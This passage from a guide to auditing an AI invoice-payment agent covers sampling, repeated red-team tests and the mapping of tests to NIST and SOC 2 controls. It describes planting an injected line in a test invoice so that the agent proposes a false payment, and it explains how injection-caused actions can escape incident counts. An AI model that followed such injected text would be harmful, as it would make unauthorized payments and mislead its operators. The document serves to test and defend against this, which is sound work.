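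One untraceable payment in a sample doesn't prove that the system is bad. Even if only 1% of payments are untraceable, a sample of 59 will include at least one about 45% of the time. The cause of the failure usually matters more than the revised estimate of the failure rate. A missing log entry is a small problem if a network fault lost it, but it could also mean that the software logs nothing after midnight. In that case, the auditor should examine all the night-time payments instead of drawing another random sample.

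Random samples often miss rare, dangerous actions. Suppose 20 of the year's 4,100 payments went to accounts the company had never paid before. A random sample of 59 payments would miss all 20 about 75% of the time, and a sample of 299 would miss them about 22% of the time. The auditor should check all 20. If all 20 are correct, the auditor knows there were no failures among the year's payments to new accounts, but the result is still compatible with a future failure rate of up to about 14%.

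A sample of last year's actions cannot show whether a system would have blocked actions that nobody attempted, which may include some of the worst. If nobody tried to delete the supplier directory, for example, only the forbidden-action tests can show whether the finance system would have allowed it.

### Repeating tests because the model varies

One direct test of each route is usually enough for the finance system, which should give the same answer whenever it receives the same forbidden request in the same state. The model's response may vary between runs. NIST, NSA and CISA describe agents as nondeterministic, meaning that the same input can lead to different actions. If an injected line in an invoice misleads the agent in one run out of twenty, a single test will miss the problem 95% of the time.

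The auditor could place such a line in a test invoice and run the task 59 times. Each run needs a new session and restored data, so that earlier attempts don't affect it. The auditor records how often the model proposes the false payment and how often the finance system makes it. If the model proposes it in six runs and the finance system refuses all six, the permissions prevented the false payments, but the model can still be misled.

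After 59 clean runs, the auditor can support a claim that the attack succeeds less than 5% of the time with that invoice, model and settings. This is weak assurance, because an attacker can keep trying. A different wording could also succeed much more often, and repeating the first one will not reveal that. The auditor therefore needs to test many different attacks and run each one repeatedly. Testing ten wordings 59 times each takes 590 runs, which is practical in a test copy if nobody has to supervise them.

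The company should repeat these runs whenever it changes the model, its instructions or its tools. If a vendor can change the model without telling customers, the log has to record the model's version. Otherwise, nobody will know which results still apply.

Incident counts can omit problems that these tests find. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as significant *uninstructed* actions that get past an operator's limits, and they treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. This distinction is reasonable for studying what agents do without an attacker. But a company that reports only control incidents could report none in a year when prompt injections in invoices repeatedly misled its agent.

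### A good design and a year of operation

A control is well designed if it would prevent the problem when people and systems follow it, but a well-designed control may not have worked all year. Suppose the finance system should refuse any payment above €5,000. The auditor can read the rule, judge that it is sensible and watch the system refuse a payment of €6,000 on 1 December, but these checks don't show that the rule was active in August.

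NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* distinguishes between whether a control is implemented correctly, whether it operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. A draft of NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) says that assessments are "not about checklists, simple pass/fail results, or generating paperwork". For the payment limit, the auditor needs a history of the setting that shows who changed it and when. Test results from several dates would also help.

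A year's log with no payments above €5,000 is weak evidence that the limit was on, because there may have been no requests above that amount. The company can test the limit every month by sending a harmless request that exceeds it and keeping the record of the refusal.

Sampling ordinary payments could also miss an interruption in the limit. If somebody switched the limit off for twelve days during a software update, a random sample of 59 from payments spread evenly over the year would miss all twelve days about 14% of the time, even if every log entry recorded whether the limit was active. The history of the setting would show the interruption, provided the administrator who switched off the limit could not also edit the history.

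### Which NIST controls the tests cover

The tests correspond to controls in NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, reproduces the current text in *Access Control (AC)* and *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. FedRAMP sorts the controls into baselines called Class B, C and D, with D containing the most controls.

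| Test | Main SP 800-53 controls | FedRAMP baselines | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and owners | AC-2, account management | B, C, D | Who approves accounts, and how often to review them |
| Shared credentials | AC-2(9), shared accounts | C, D | When to allow sharing |
| Dormant credentials | AC-2(3), disabling accounts | C, D | How long an account may stay unused |
| Granted and used permissions | AC-6 and AC-6(7), least privilege and its review | C, D | Which roles to review, and how often |
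| Forbidden actions | AC-3, access enforcement | B, C, D | The access rules themselves |
| Revocation | AC-3(8), revocation of access | None | When revocation takes effect |
| Known actions | AU-2, AU-3 and AU-12, events and record content | B, C, D | Which events to log |
| Reconciliation | AU-6(3), comparing separate logs | C, D | Which logs to compare |
| Tracing to a person | AU-10, non-repudiation | D | Which actions need this proof |
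| Old records | AU-11(1), long-term retrieval | None | How to keep records retrievable |
| Protection from the agent | AU-9, protection of logs | B, C, D | Who receives alerts |

A company can satisfy a control with a poor choice in the last column. If it decides to disable accounts after three years without use, an auditor who checks only compliance with AC-2(3) has to pass an account that nobody has used for two years, so a useful audit report also comments on the choice. AC-3(8) is in none of the baselines, so an auditor cannot assume from a FedRAMP certification alone that anyone has timed how quickly a service revokes access.

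NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI with control overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a complete set of controls and guidance tailored to a particular use. The planned series includes one overlay for single agents and another for several agents working together, but in late October 2026 NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases. The only overlay text available there was an annotated outline for predictive AI, released in January, which does not cover paying invoices with a language model. Until NIST publishes the agent overlays, the auditor has to apply the general controls and explain how each one fits an agent.

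### What a SOC 2 report can and cannot support

Ruth's company rents its finance system, so its auditor cannot inspect everything directly. The vendor will probably offer a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a service provider's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period, often six or twelve months, so it is much better evidence for an auditor who has to judge a whole year.

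Several of the criteria clearly apply to agents, although they were not written with agents in mind. *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点 人間のIDを借りるエージェントをどう監査するか* (三村, 2026), a Japanese guide to auditing agents that borrow human identities, tells companies to review CC6.1 to CC6.3, CC8.1 and CC9.2. CC6.1 to CC6.3 deal with access, and the identity and permission tests provide evidence mainly for these. CC8.1 deals with changes to systems, such as a new model or an extra tool, and CC9.2 deals with suppliers, such as Salesloft.

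Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that AICPA's draft adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although accountants may adopt it earlier. Even a recent, favourable SOC 2 report that Ruth's company receives today may therefore contain no test aimed at prompt injection.

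A favourable report may not cover the vendor's agent, so the auditor should check that the system description includes the agent, its tools and the service that issues its tokens. The report cannot cover an agent that the vendor added after the examination period ended. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026), AICPA is consulting on changes to the rules for system descriptions.

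Certificates and summaries omit most of what an auditor needs. The full report lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions, which can exist even when the overall opinion is favourable. It usually also names controls that customers must operate themselves. These matter because the vendor might pass every test even if Ruth's company gives its agent a token that can pay anyone. Some reports leave out subcontractors, so the auditor may need a separate report on the company that stores the vendor's tokens.

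A provider that relies on SOC 2 for its FedRAMP Class A certification must supply the complete Type 2 report, not just a certificate. It must also supply verified documents about the engagement and any bridge letter, which covers the time since the report's period ended. A bridge letter is normally the provider's own statement, so it is weaker evidence than the accountant's tests. A customer can ask for the same documents.

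Accountants have warned in the Journal of Accountancy that the push for high-volume SOC services may reduce the quality and objectivity of the examinations. An auditor can therefore check how many items the examining accountant sampled, how the accountant chose them, and whether the tests went beyond reading policies and interviewing staff.

Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company are offering a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks. It may cover questions that SOC 2 leaves open, but an auditor cannot tell from a vendor's certificate which permissions a customer later gave the agent or whether the customer's logs record what it did.

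The company's financial auditor may also want the results of these tests. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that AICPA guidance issued in October advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, including indirectly through other parts of the business. It would be hard to justify leaving an agent that pays 4,100 invoices a year out of that assessment. For the parts of the system that a vendor runs, the most useful request is for a test account in which the auditor can perform known actions, try forbidden ones and time a revocation. If the vendor refuses, the auditor should list those controls as untested.
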